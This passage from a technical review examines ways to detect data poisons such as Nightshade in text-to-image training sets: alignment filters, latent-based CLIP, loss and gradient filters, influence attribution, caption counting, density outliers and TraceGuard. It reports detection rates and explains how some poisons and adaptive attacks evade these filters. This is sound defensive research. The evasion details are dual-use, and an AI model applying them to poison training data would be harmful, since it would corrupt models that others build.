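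This is plausible, but the alignment test doesn't establish it. The test measured how many poisons the filter caught, and the encoders differ in architecture and training data as well as in task. Any of these differences could limit how well a perturbation made for one encoder works on the other. A better test would be to train two encoders with the same architecture on the same images, one to match captions and one to reconstruct the images, and then measure how far a perturbation built for the reconstruction encoder moves the caption-matching encoder's features.

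A poison can also keep its alignment score without shifting the image in a hidden feature space. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) describes poisoned images that contain a small, naturally placed logo. A model trained on them learns to add the logo to its pictures unprompted. The logo is visible, but it hardly changes the CLIP score because the caption still describes the rest of the scene.

The same problem appears in preference data, where each item is a pair of images with a label for the better one. *The Alignment Illusion* poisons such data. When annotators judged the poisoned pairs again without knowing the labels, they chose the attacker's intended label 91.67% of the time, so a check for wrong labels would keep most of those pairs.

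### An alignment model that reads latents

If the poison is visible only in the latent, the obvious remedy is an alignment model that compares captions with latents. Shan and colleagues suggest that a customised alignment model might catch more of their poisons, but they leave this to future work.

Becker, Wendler and colleagues (2025) have since built a suitable model for another purpose. In *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP*, they wanted to score partly finished images during generation without the slow step of decoding them first. They passed 2.7 billion web images through SDXL's latent encoder and trained a new CLIP model on the resulting latents and the images' captions. Its image encoder takes the same kind of 64 by 64 grid as SDXL-Turbo's denoiser, and its score uses the same cosine formula as ordinary CLIP.

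Latent-CLIP identifies the contents of ordinary images about as well as regular CLIP does. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, the smaller of its two versions classified 68.8% of images correctly, compared with 66.5% and 72.8% for two regular CLIP models of similar size. The larger version reached 73.5%, which matched or beat its counterparts. Becker and colleagues tested it on classifying images, generating images and avoiding harmful content, but not on poisons. No other published work appears to have tested it on poisons either.

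There is good reason to expect that scoring the caption against the image's latent would help. If the latent of a dog photograph resembles a cat's, a model that has learned what cat latents look like should give the caption "a dog on a lawn" a low score. The defender wouldn't need to know which encoder the attacker used, because a poison does little harm unless it moves the trainer's latents, and if it does move them, it might show up in the score.

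But the latent is an imperfect copy of a cat's. The limit on visible change probably leaves some of the dog in it, and Latent-CLIP might respond to that part while the denoiser learns from the rest. Latent-CLIP is also a neural network, so an attacker with a copy could search for a perturbation that keeps its score high. This would be harder than before, because the filter and the denoiser now use the same latent, which would have to pass as a dog in the filter and still teach the denoiser to draw cats.

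The filter would also have to match the image model's latent encoder. MOSS-Image uses the encoder from FLUX.2, and Qwen-Image uses one from a video model, so a filter trained on SDXL latents wouldn't work for either. Training the smaller Latent-CLIP took about 13,500 GPU-hours (more than four days on 128 GPUs). A large laboratory could easily do that for each new encoder, but a small group might not be able to.

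A first experiment would take far less work, because Becker and colleagues have already trained a Latent-CLIP model for SDXL's encoder. Someone could make a few hundred Nightshade images with that encoder, score them and their originals with both ordinary CLIP and Latent-CLIP, and compare recall at a false-positive rate of 10%. If recall rose from 47% to 90% or more, the remedy would be worth developing. If it barely rose, either the poisoned latents are less cat-like than the usual account implies or Latent-CLIP isn't sensitive to the part of them that matters for poisoning.

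### Why a good quality filter can be a bad poison filter

Gadre and colleagues judged their filters by how well the resulting CLIP models performed on 38 tasks. At the largest scale, a model trained on the whole pool classified 72.3% of ImageNet images correctly. Keeping only the top 30% by alignment score raised this to 76.4%, and adding the filter on image content raised it to 79.2%. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) still uses the top-30% rule as the baseline for its automated curators.

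Image-text alignment scores don't measure poison. Raw web data contains enormous numbers of captions that are file names, advertising slogans or descriptions of some other picture, and a model trains better without them. According to *BlendFusion*, a low CLIP score typically indicates a caption that doesn't match or an image that is hard to describe reliably. A filter can remove most of these pairs and improve the average result on 38 tasks while leaving in a few hundred poisons aimed at one word, because those poisons would hardly change the average.

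Filtering by image-text alignment may even raise the share of poison in the training set. In the test by Shan and colleagues, 53% of the Nightshade poisons scored higher than the lowest-scoring tenth of clean LAION images. Those clean images had passed LAION's cut-off, so these poisons would have passed it too, if the test used English captions and the same version of CLIP. At least 53% of poisons would then survive a filter that only about 10% of ordinary web pairs survive, and the share of poison would rise about fivefold. The estimate also assumes that the poisons have captions as good as those in the test, which would not be true of images that artists upload without a proper description.

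Newer scoring models may not avoid this problem. Some dataset builders have a small vision-language model grade each pair instead. *Trust the Model* (2025) checked such grades, on a scale from 1 to 10, for 4,994 pairs and found that pairs with higher grades also had higher CLIP similarity. This supports using the grades to find good captions, but it also suggests that they measure much the same thing as CLIP and so may miss the same poisons. Like CLIP, the grader takes the picture as input, not the trainer's latent.

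Builders who judge filters by model quality may also filter less. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* describes an early experiment that added limits on size, brightness, saturation, watermarks and similar properties, but not on alignment. The extra filter kept 43% of the images and made the model worse on three of four measures. On one benchmark, the model's score for rendering text fell from 0.52 to 0.12, and the team left the filter out. That decision was sensible for image quality, but the experiment contained no known poisons, so it could not show whether the filter would have caught any.

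## Do they stand out in training loss or gradients?

When Shan and colleagues filtered by training loss, they caught 47% of their poisons, the same share that the alignment filter had caught, even though the loss depends on the trainer's latent and an ordinary alignment score does not. A cat-like latent with the caption "a dog on a lawn" should produce a large error.

### What the loss measures for one image

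Training minimises an average over the whole dataset. To score one image $x$ with its caption $y$, a builder computes the loss for that pair alone:

$$\ell = \left\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,\,t,\,\tau_\theta(y)\big)\right\rVert_2^2 \qquad\text{with}\qquad z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\mathcal{E}(x) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

As before, $\mathcal{E}(x)$ is the image's latent, $\epsilon$ is the added noise, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser's estimate of that noise given the encoded caption $\tau_\theta(y)$. $\bar\alpha_t$ sets the mix of latent and noise. It falls from 1 at step $t=0$, where the latent is intact, to 0 at the last step, where only noise remains. Because $t$ and $\epsilon$ are random, a filter has to average over several draws.

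Any estimate of the noise implies an estimate of the latent underneath it. If $\hat z_0$ is that implied latent, the same loss becomes

$$\ell = \frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\big\lVert \mathcal{E}(x) - \hat z_0\big\rVert_2^2$$

The loss is therefore high when the latent differs from the one the model predicts from the caption. For a clean-caption poison captioned "dog", the denoiser predicts a dog-like latent, but the actual latent is cat-like. The scoring model must not have trained on the poisons, or it will have learned to predict cat-like latents for "dog".

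This version of the formula also suggests why the signal may be weak. The denoiser relies on the caption most when the noise is heavy, but the fraction in front is then close to zero and shrinks the error. When the noise is light, the fraction is large, but the caption hardly matters because the cat is already visible in the noisy latent. The mismatch should show up mainly at intermediate noise levels, and averaging over all levels dilutes it.

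### Filtering by loss

Shan and colleagues scored each pair with a clean pretrained model and flagged those with the highest loss, at a false-positive rate of 10%. Precision was 73%, which implies about 1.7 clean images per poison in the test. Of 300 poisons, 159 remained, and attack success fell by less than 5 percentage points. (A loss filter did about as well against adversarially mislabelled images, catching 45% at a false-positive rate of 5%.)

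In the example of 300 poisons among 294,000 "dragon" captions, this filter would catch 141 poisons and flag about 29,400 clean images. Roughly one in 210 flagged images would be a poison, even though the builder had searched only the poisoned concept.

A builder could run the loss filter and the alignment filter together. If their errors were independent, about 84 of the 300 poisons would get past both, and the builder would lose 19% of clean images. Those 84 poisons are still more than the 50 that were enough for a success rate of 70% to 80% on SDXL. But the number left depends heavily on how much the filters overlap. They would leave 159 poisons if they caught the same ones and only 18 if they caught entirely different ones. Shan and colleagues report the filters separately, so the combination is worth testing.

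### Why clean images also have high loss

Shan and colleagues attribute the weak result to the clean data, because web images are so varied and noisy that many of them also have high loss. A model that has rarely seen a pangolin predicts pangolin latents badly. A caption such as "our holiday" gives the denoiser almost no information about the picture. A crowded market or a page of circuit diagrams may be hard to predict even with an excellent caption.

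Even a perfect model would have some loss, as Xu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value*, explain. Many different images could have produced the same noisy input, and the prediction with the lowest expected error is their average. The error that remains is the spread of the possible originals around that average. For a model that predicts the clean data directly, with $x_0$ for the original and $x_t$ for its noisy version, the lowest achievable loss at step $t$ is

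$$J_t^{*} = \mathbb{E}_{x_t}\left[\operatorname{tr}\,\operatorname{Cov}(x_0 \mid x_t)\right]$$

This minimum is close to zero when the noise is light and rises to the variance of the dataset when the noise is heavy. It depends on the data and the noise settings, not on the network. Xu and colleagues developed ways to estimate it for large datasets, so developers can tell how much of a model's loss better training could remove. But their estimate is an average over a dataset, so it doesn't give a baseline for each image. If one dog photograph has a high loss, a developer still can't tell whether the picture is hard for any model, the scoring model is poor at it, or the caption and latent don't match.

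Comparing two losses for the same image might separate these cases. The builder could compute the loss once with the caption and once with an empty caption, using the same noise both times. Subtracting one from the other would cancel much of the image's own difficulty and show how much the caption helped. The word "dog" should lower the loss on a clean dog photograph, but lower it less, or even raise it, on a poison. Vague captions would also lower the loss very little, so they would still cause false positives. This suggestion is untested, and it requires a model that can also denoise without a caption.

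### What a loss filter throws away

The clean images that a loss filter removes, a tenth of the dataset, tend to be unusual ones. Shan and colleagues warn that such images greatly improve a model on borderline cases, so removing them would probably hurt it significantly. The filter is especially likely to remove pictures of things newer than the scoring model, which are often the reason for collecting new data.

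Research on data selection gives some support to this worry. *Alchemist* (2025) uses a learned rater to rank text-to-image training pairs. It tracked the loss and gradient size of 10,000 pairs while a small model trained. The top-ranked pairs had consistently low loss, but their gradients changed very little. The method therefore drops the very top of the ranking and samples mostly from the middle and later ranks, where images are detailed but still learnable. A loss filter keeps all the easy images and may remove some of the more useful ones.

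Filtering can help the attacker if it removes a larger share of a concept's clean images than of its poisons, because the poisons compete with those clean images. Suppose the filter removes 47% of the dragon poisons. If it also removes 10% of the clean dragon images, the ratio of poisoned to clean images falls by 41%. But if dragons are hard for the scoring model and the filter removes 60% of the clean ones, the ratio rises by about a third. A builder can avoid most of this danger by setting a separate cut-off for each concept, so that dragon images are compared only with other dragon images.

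### Do gradients show more?

The loss is a single number, while the gradient has one number for each model parameter, showing how a training step on the image would change that parameter. Two images with equal loss can push the model in different directions, so a poison that pushes "dog" towards "cat" might have an unusual gradient.

Shan and colleagues tested this with a one-class support vector machine, a standard outlier-detection method that draws a boundary around most of the examples and flags whatever falls outside. When 1% of the data was poisoned, it caught less than 32% of the poisons at a 10% false-positive rate. In a set of 10,000 images, it would flag fewer than 32 of the 100 poisons along with 990 clean images, so at most about 3% of the flagged images would be poisons.

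The gradients did worse than the plain loss, possibly because an outlier detector flags only gradients that lie far from the rest. Nightshade's poisons are effective because they push the model consistently in one direction, which makes their gradients similar to each other but not necessarily far from those of clean images. An image's gradient also reflects its pose, its background and the random noise drawn for it, which vary among clean images too. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, similarly reports that most defences applied during training remain largely ineffective against clean-caption attacks on machine-learning models in general, because the poisoned samples look statistically normal.

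### Loss at particular noise levels

If averaging over noise levels hides the signal, a filter could look at each level separately. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (Styborski, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned LAION-Aesthetic images at 21 noise levels. For clean images, the median loss fell from its maximum at $t=0$ to almost zero at the last step. At $t=0$ the input contains none of the noise the denoiser has to estimate, so its best estimate is zero. At the last step the input is the noise itself, so the denoiser only has to copy it.

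The poison raised the loss at low and middle timesteps and left it unchanged at both ends of the range. A filter could therefore ignore the ends, and it should always compare images at the same timesteps, because the loss logged for an image during training may depend more on the randomly drawn timestep than on the image.

However, this was an easy case because the attack, AdvDM, chooses its perturbation to maximize the loss. Nightshade matches latents instead, so Styborski and colleagues classify it as an encoder attack. They tested a different encoder attack on textual inversion, one that moves an image's latent towards that of an unrelated target image.

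Textual inversion teaches a trained model to draw a new object from a few photographs. It adds a new word and trains only that word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. The table shows how similar the resulting pictures were to clean photographs of the object; higher scores are better.

| Training images | Ordinary training | Only steps from 600 of 1,000 | JPEG compression | JPEG and steps from 600 | Full defence |
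|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| AdvDM, raises the loss | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| AdvDM reversed, lowers the loss | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Encoder attack | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

The full defence compresses the images, trains only at noisier steps and counts the error only in the part of the image that shows the object.

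Restricting training to noisier steps helped against AdvDM but barely helped against the encoder attack, which makes sense because an encoder attack changes the latent, and some of the latent remains at every step except the last. The encoder attack's gradients were largest at steps with low and medium noise, but so were those of clean images. A detector for Nightshade probably can't rely on a distinctive gradient peak at low noise.

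The reversed version of AdvDM suggests that loss filters in general are unreliable, because it makes images easier to denoise and still cuts the similarity from 0.46 to 0.33. An attacker who expects a loss filter could add a term to the Nightshade objective that keeps the loss low, though this would weaken the attack somewhat. Encoder attacks may already lower the loss slightly without being designed to. On average, latents from the encoder attack had less fine-grained variation than clean ones, as did those from reversed AdvDM.

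### From five photographs to a web corpus

The pattern of loss across noise levels should carry over to large-scale training, at least for models that predict noise, because they use the same loss. Flow-matching models predict a combination of image and noise. At any one noise level, this multiplies every image's loss by the same factor, so the ranking of images stays the same. But an average across noise levels weights each level differently than it would for a noise-predicting model, and a cut-off tuned on one kind of model may not suit the other.

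The defence is much harder to transfer to training from scratch. Textual inversion can skip the lighter noise levels because the denoiser can already handle them. A model trained from scratch has to learn every level, since generating a picture passes through all of them. The defence also requires the object's location in each picture. It makes poisoned images less harmful but doesn't identify them.

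The textual-inversion tests also differ from large-scale training because every training image was poisoned, leaving no clean images of the object to weaken the poisons' effect or be wrongly flagged. In the group's own dataset, each object had just five photographs. The gradients in these tests were for one word's embedding, whereas large-scale training changes the weights of the entire denoiser.

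### Loss over the course of training

How an image's loss changes during training might reveal more than how large the loss is. *Data Pruning in Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) describes two loss-based scores for choosing training images. The first is the image's loss after a short initial round of training. The second is the number of times its loss rises from one pass through the data to the next, measured at a fixed noise level to remove the variation between steps. Both scores were designed for shrinking datasets, but a builder could also record them to look for poison. The second requires several passes, so it doesn't work in a run that uses each image only once.

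There is also no obvious early phase in which the model learns only from clean images. With the encoder attack, Styborski and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.09 after 1,000 training steps and again after 10,000. On clean images, the score rose from 0.36 to 0.44. They conclude that stopping training early can't avoid the poison.

There was a clear difference in where the loss fell. Textual inversion reduced the error mainly inside the object when training on clean photographs, but reduced it by the same proportion in the object and the background when training on poisoned ones, including those from the encoder attack. Someone fine-tuning on a small set could check for this pattern. On a web corpus, the check would require an outline of the relevant object in every image, and a handful of poisons among thousands of clean images might not produce the pattern.

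### Tracing a corrupted word back to its images

If a trained model draws cats when asked for dogs, its builder can try to find which training images caused this. The direct method is to remove each image in turn and retrain, but *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that this is infeasible. Influence functions instead estimate the effect of giving one example slightly more weight. According to *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models* (2025), they require a lot of computation involving the curvature of the loss, and in deep networks the results are sensitive to training settings.

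TracIn, a simpler method, uses copies of the model saved during training. With $\theta_k$ for the parameters of copy $k$ and $\eta_k$ for the learning rate at that point, the influence of image $i$ on a test example is

$$I_i = \sum_k \eta_k\,\nabla \ell_i(\theta_k)\cdot\nabla \ell_{\text{test}}(\theta_k)$$

The value is positive when a training step on image $i$ also reduces the loss on the test example. To investigate the dog attack, the builder would use a cat picture with the caption "dog" as the test example. The images that taught the model this association should score highest. This is much more specific than checking whether a gradient looks unusual, but the builder must first find the damage by training a model and testing it word by word.

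Noise levels distort these estimates as well. *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that recalculating the influence of apparently unimportant images at the step where each had its largest gradient made some of them look influential. The fluctuation was 42.8% in a dataset of 10,000 images. A builder who used each image's random training step could therefore flag images largely by chance. Later work on attribution for diffusion models includes *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), which aims to make it more efficient, and *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026). Even with perfect attribution, a builder would still have to separate the poisons from influential clean images.

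*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of influence without computing gradients. It starts from the observation that a small set of poisons has to influence training collectively. To a first approximation, their effect depends on how often the attack's pattern occurs and on whether their gradients reinforce each other. An attacker can make each example look ordinary, but can't remove that shared effect without weakening the attack. *TraceGuard* therefore uses fixed public encoders to look for traces of the effect in the relationships between examples.

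Across 19 attack set-ups, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of poisons and 5.4% of clean examples, but it failed against some adaptive attacks. The attacks targeted models that match images with text or answer questions about images, not models that generate images. Nightshade would be a harder test, because a public image encoder would probably still place a poisoned dog image among clean dog images.

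## Can comparison with the rest of the corpus expose them?

Alignment scores and training loss measure one image at a time. A builder can also check whether an image or group of images is unusual compared with the rest of the dataset. The simplest comparison uses only the captions. If an attacker adds hundreds of pictures with the word "dragon" in their captions, the word becomes more common, and a builder who counts words might notice the increase.

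### Counting captions

Shan and colleagues use "frequency analysis" to mean tracking concept frequency. Other papers use the term for studying spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness and colour vary across a single image.

The group first measured how much concept frequencies vary without any attack. They compared two random samples of 500,000 pairs from LAION-5B and repeated this ten times. On average, the frequency of more than 19% of concepts differed by over 30% between the two samples. They then added 300 poisons per concept to the training data of the model they trained from scratch. For more than 91% of the targeted concepts, this changed the frequency by less than 30%. A detector with a 30% threshold would falsely flag about a fifth of concepts when there is no attack and miss about 90% of the targeted concepts when there is one.

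But a fixed percentage is a poor threshold. The large differences between samples probably come mostly from rare concepts. If a concept appears about 22 times in each sample, chance alone produces a gap of more than 30% about a third of the time. If it appears 2,000 times, chance practically never produces a gap that large. A builder could instead compare each rise with the variation expected by chance, which is roughly the square root of the count. The table makes this comparison for the average concept in that model's training data and for the dragon examples.

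| Training set | Clean images of the concept | Poisons added | Rise in the count | Typical chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average targeted concept, 1 million pairs | 2,260 | 300 | 13% | 2% |
| "Dragon", 600 million pairs | 294,000 | 300 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| "Dragon", 600 million pairs | 294,000 | 12,500 | 4% | 0.2% |
| "Dragon", 100,000 new pairs | 49 | 100 | 204% | 14% |

Chance variation hides only the 300 poisons among 600 million pairs. Real change in the mix of concepts is a bigger obstacle. Shan and colleagues point out that this mix shifts with the news, fashion and the country where the images were collected. A popular fantasy series could easily raise the frequency of "dragon" by 4% or 13% from one crawl to the next.

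A sudden tripling in a word's count is harder to dismiss. Counting is therefore most useful for small batches of new images, where about a hundred poisons are also known to work. Counting can't identify which of the 149 dragon pictures are poisons, but the builder can use it to choose which word's images to check with a slower filter.

Counting also works only if the attacker adds images. The count stays the same when an illustrator alters pictures they would have published anyway, or when someone buys an expired domain and swaps the images behind captions the dataset already lists.

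### Outliers in feature space

Other methods compare the images themselves, using the features that some encoder assigns to them. Activation clustering splits the features of one class into two groups and treats the smaller group as suspect. The spectral-signatures method finds the direction $v$ along which the features of a class vary most, and scores each image by how far it lies from the class average in that direction:

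$$\text{score}_i = \big((h_i - \bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the feature vector of image $i$ and $\bar h$ is the class average. Poisons that share a feature stretch the class in one direction, so they should get high scores.

Both methods come from work on classifiers, where every image has exactly one label. In a captioned dataset, all the images that mention "dog" could serve as a class, but they would be far more varied. Even on classifiers, these methods have a mediocre record. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) notes that they tend to discard large amounts of clean data to catch the poisons. It cites an evaluation on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, in which none of five detection criteria isolated clean data precisely enough and several did worse than random selection against at least one attack.

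Density methods look at an image's immediate surroundings instead. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, used them to find backdoor poisons in the training data of CLIP models. They trained a CLIP model on the suspect dataset, computed the features of every training image, and compared the images in random batches of 1,024. One of their scores, the simplified local outlier factor, is

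$$\text{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\,\in\,\text{NN}_k(q)}\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}$$

where $\text{NN}_k(q)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of image $q$, and $k$-dist is an image's distance to its own $k$-th nearest neighbour. The score is about 1 for an image in a neighbourhood of even density and higher for one that is more isolated than its neighbours.

The random batches matter because images with the same trigger lie close together, so in the full dataset they would be each other's nearest neighbours and wouldn't look isolated. If 0.01% of the data is poisoned, only about one batch in ten contains any poisons, and those batches usually contain just one.

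The table gives results for two kinds of attack, each with two types of image encoder. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poison gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean image, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Poison | Image encoder | Share of data | Attack success | SLOF's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch, false caption | ResNet-50 | 0.01% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Visible patch, true caption | ResNet-50 | 0.07% | 95% | 97.1% |
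| Visible patch, false caption | ViT-B/16 | 0.1% | 99.8% | 96.4% |
| Visible patch, true caption | ViT-B/16 | 0.07% | 19% | 71.5% |

True captions made the poisons harder to find with both encoders. Cognitive Distillation, an older detector that looks for the smallest part of an image that preserves the model's output, failed completely. With ResNet-50, its AUC fell from 97.2% on patches with false captions to 48.7%, about chance, on patches with true ones.

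Density scoring took 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs for a dataset of about 2.3 million pairs, compared with 11.2 hours for Cognitive Distillation. This excludes training the CLIP model, which took about 100 GPU-hours for each attack. Huang and colleagues then removed the 10% of images with the highest scores on a related density measure and trained a new ResNet-50 CLIP model on the rest. This brought attack success below 1% for most triggers and barely affected performance on clean images. When poisons made up 0.01% of the dataset, at most one in 1,000 removed images was a poison, so the procedure cleans the dataset but does little to identify which images are poisons.

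The scores also flagged images that nobody had planted, including 798 similar pictures captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". The researchers recovered a trigger pattern for this caption from their own model and from a published one. When they pasted the patterns onto ordinary test images, the attack succeeded 92% and 99% of the time. A dense group of odd images can therefore be harmful even if nobody planted it.

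The method may be less reliable than these figures suggest. Li and colleagues tested it on a patch backdoor in a subset of 100,000 pairs from the same source. It caught 4.8% of the poisons and flagged 4.95% of the clean examples, which is no better than random flagging. The smaller dataset may partly explain this, because a CLIP model trained on it may not learn the trigger as a distinct feature.

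Nightshade would probably be difficult to detect this way for the same reason. A patch stands out in CLIP's features once the model has learned to associate it with a caption. With ViT-B/16, the attack that used true captions succeeded only 19% of the time, and detection was also worst in that case. A CLIP model trained on Nightshade images gains little from learning the perturbation, since the visible dog is already enough to match the image to its caption. The features of poisoned dog images should therefore lie among those of other dog images, at an ordinary density.

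### What a group of poisons must have in common

TraceGuard, the filter that Li and colleagues proposed, builds on the combined influence that an effective group of poisons must have. To put this as a formula, let $J$ measure how strongly the trained model shows the behaviour the attacker wants. The poisons raise it by $\Delta J$, and the attack succeeds if the rise reaches some minimum $\kappa$. To a first approximation,

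$$\Delta J = R + \epsilon\sum_{z\in\mathcal{Z}} I(z)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the share of poisons in the dataset, and $z$ is a pattern that several poisons have in common, such as a trigger, a phrase or an association between two concepts. $I(z)$ is the combined influence of the poisons with that pattern, and $R$ is everything the approximation leaves out. If $R$ is too small to make the attack succeed by itself, at least one pattern must satisfy

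$$I(z) \ge \frac{\kappa - |R|}{\epsilon\,|\mathcal{Z}|}$$

where $|\mathcal{Z}|$ is the number of patterns. The rarer the poisons, the more influence they need.

The influence is strongest when the poisons' gradients reinforce each other. In a linear layer, an example's gradient combines the layer's input $h_i$ with the error signal $\delta_i$ at its output. For two examples, the agreement between the gradients is

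$$\langle g_i, g_j\rangle = \langle h_i, h_j\rangle\,\langle \delta_i, \delta_j\rangle$$

Two poisons therefore reinforce each other if the model represents them similarly and both push its output in the same direction.

This describes Nightshade well, because its poisons all give the denoiser cat-like latents paired with the word "dog". But $h_i$ comes from inside the model, which the builder has not yet trained. TraceGuard instead uses features from a public CLIP model, which works only if the attack is also detectable in those features.

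TraceGuard's basic measure is neighbour support. For an example with image $x_i$ and text $y_i$, it finds the 10 images most similar to $x_i$ and averages the similarity between their texts and $y_i$:

$$\text{support}(i) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j\in N_{\text{image}}(i)}\cos\big(\mathcal{T}(y_i),\mathcal{T}(y_j)\big)$$

$N_{\text{image}}(i)$ is the set of 10 image neighbours, and $\mathcal{T}$ is CLIP's text encoder. A low value means that similar pictures have different captions. TraceGuard combines this with five other features:

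- Text-to-image support finds the examples with the most similar texts and checks whether their images are similar too.
- Neighbour disagreement moves from an example to its image neighbours and then to their text neighbours, repeats this in the opposite order, and measures how much the two sets of destinations differ.
- The support gap measures how much similarity drops when the comparison switches from images to texts for the same neighbours, or the other way round.
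- Text-span frequency records how common the text's most common short phrase is in the whole dataset.
- Erasure gain measures how much neighbour support improves when a phrase is deleted from the text.

Many clean examples have an extreme value on one of these features, so TraceGuard combines the features into five rankings and counts how many of them place each example in their top 10%. It picks the ranking whose top examples have the highest counts, then decides what share $p$ of that ranking to place above the cut. For each possible $p$, it calculates the contrast $c$, which is the average count above the cut minus the average below it. It chooses the cut with the highest value of $p(c-2)$. For example, it would prefer a cut at 5% with a contrast of 3, which scores 0.05, to a cut at 10% with a contrast of 2.4, which scores 0.04.

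The last step revises this selection. If many of the suspects contain the same uncommon phrase, TraceGuard can instead select every example with that phrase, including those it had ranked lower. If there is no such phrase, it looks for a small group of examples with the highest values of some feature, separated from the rest by a sharp drop. On the MP-Nav attack, the revision raised recall from 5% to 100% and cut the false-positive rate from 20.1% to 4.4%.

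### How TraceGuard performed

Across the 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard's recall averaged 98.4% and a plain alignment filter's averaged 36.5%, with similar false-positive rates (5.4% and 4.6%). Seven of the attacks targeted the training of CLIP-style models, nine targeted vision-language models that write text, two targeted image encoders, and one targeted a retrieval model, but none targeted a text-to-image model.

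Shadowcast and MP-Nav, two attacks on vision-language models, are probably the closest to Nightshade. Both keep each image-text pair plausible while teaching the model to confuse one concept with another. The alignment filter caught none of these poisons and TraceGuard caught all of them, which is good evidence that comparing examples with each other can work where checking each pair alone fails. But Li and colleagues repeated the test with four other public encoders and found that the result depended heavily on which encoder they used.

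| Public encoder | Shadowcast, recall | Shadowcast, false positives | MP-Nav, recall | MP-Nav, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (default) | 100% | 7.4% | 100% | 4.5% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 2% | 5.1% | 0% | 5.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 3% | 11.3% | 0% | 11.3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 100% | 49.9% | 100% | 53.3% |
| SigLIP Base | 100% | 7.4% | 0% | 9.7% |

A builder facing an unknown attack can't tell in advance which row applies. The default encoder also performed best on these two attacks, so the headline average may somewhat overstate performance.

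The share of poisons also mattered. When the group varied it for the BadCLIP++ attack, TraceGuard caught no poisons at the four shares tested between zero and 5%, though it removed 10% of each dataset. In the main test it had caught all of them at a share of about 0.3%, so rarity alone can't explain the misses. But a filter that can miss every poison when several percent of the examples are poisoned is worrying for web data, where the share is likely to be far smaller.

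High recall also didn't guarantee safety. TraceGuard removed 91% of the ToxicTextCLIP poisons, but the rest were enough for the attack to work, and its success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%. The same could happen with Nightshade, which can work with as few as 50 poisons.

Li and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows how TraceGuard works. For BadCLIP++, they altered the images to fit their neighbourhoods better and varied the wording of the target text. With four wordings, recall fell to 1%, but attack success without any filter also fell, from 87% to 8%. This supports the theory that a poison can only become harder to detect by becoming less effective. But this trade-off didn't appear with another attack, Text-Guided Backdoor. Using two wordings cut recall from 100% to 13% without weakening the attack. After filtering, it still succeeded 16% of the time, compared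 with under 2% for the original version.

On datasets with no poison, TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of the examples. It removed 20% of a dataset made of equal parts of four clean sources, including 41% of the examples from one source and only 6% from another. A web crawl also mixes many sources, so a builder could lose a large part of one source even if none of it was poisoned, and couldn't treat the number of removals as evidence of an attack.

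In two tests that combined four attacks in one dataset, TraceGuard found at least 90% of the poisons from three of the attacks but almost none from BadCLIP++. On the web, many artists may be protecting different subjects at the same time, so a filter that flags only one suspicious set of images could miss some of the poisons.

### A poisoned dog among its neighbours

The tests didn't include Nightshade, so the expected results in the table are inferred from the definitions of the features. The table covers a dirty-caption poison and a clean-caption poison, both aimed at the word "dog".

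| Feature | Cat photograph, caption "dog" | Altered dog photograph, caption "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour support | Low, because similar images have cat captions | Normal, because similar images have dog captions |
| Text-to-image support | Low, because similar captions belong to dog pictures | Normal |
| Neighbour disagreement | High | Normal |
| Support gap | Large | Normal |
| Text-span frequency | Same as for clean dog captions | Same as for clean dog captions |
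| Erasure gain | High, because the caption fits better without "dog" | None, because "dog" fits the neighbours |

If CLIP places the altered photograph among dogs, all of TraceGuard's measurements look ordinary. The text features probably wouldn't help, because Nightshade takes its captions from real image-text pairs, and those captions may share no phrase beyond the targeted word.

"Normal" may be slightly too strong. The ordinary alignment filter did better than random flagging on Nightshade, and neighbour support might pick up the same slight disturbance in CLIP's features. But there is no reason to expect recall near 98%.

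### Comparing two encoders

A builder could keep TraceGuard's reasoning and change the encoder. If $N_{\text{latent}}(i)$ is the set of 10 images whose latents are closest to that of image $i$, neighbour support becomes

$$\text{support}(i) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j\in N_{\text{latent}}(i)}\cos\big(\mathcal{T}(y_i),\mathcal{T}(y_j)\big)$$

A poisoned dog photograph with a cat-like latent should then have neighbours with cat captions. The builder could also find each image's neighbours twice, once by latent and once by CLIP features, and flag images whose two lists have little in common. An ordinary dog photograph should have dogs on both lists, while a poisoned one should have cats on the latent list.

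Raw latents are bad at finding similar subjects, because they preserve the position and colour of everything in the picture. The closest latent to a brown dog on a lawn may belong to a brown chair on a lawn. The two lists would then disagree for many clean images, making the poisons hard to pick out. A model that recognises subjects in latents, such as Becker and colleagues' Latent-CLIP, should give more useful neighbours, though nobody appears to have tried this.

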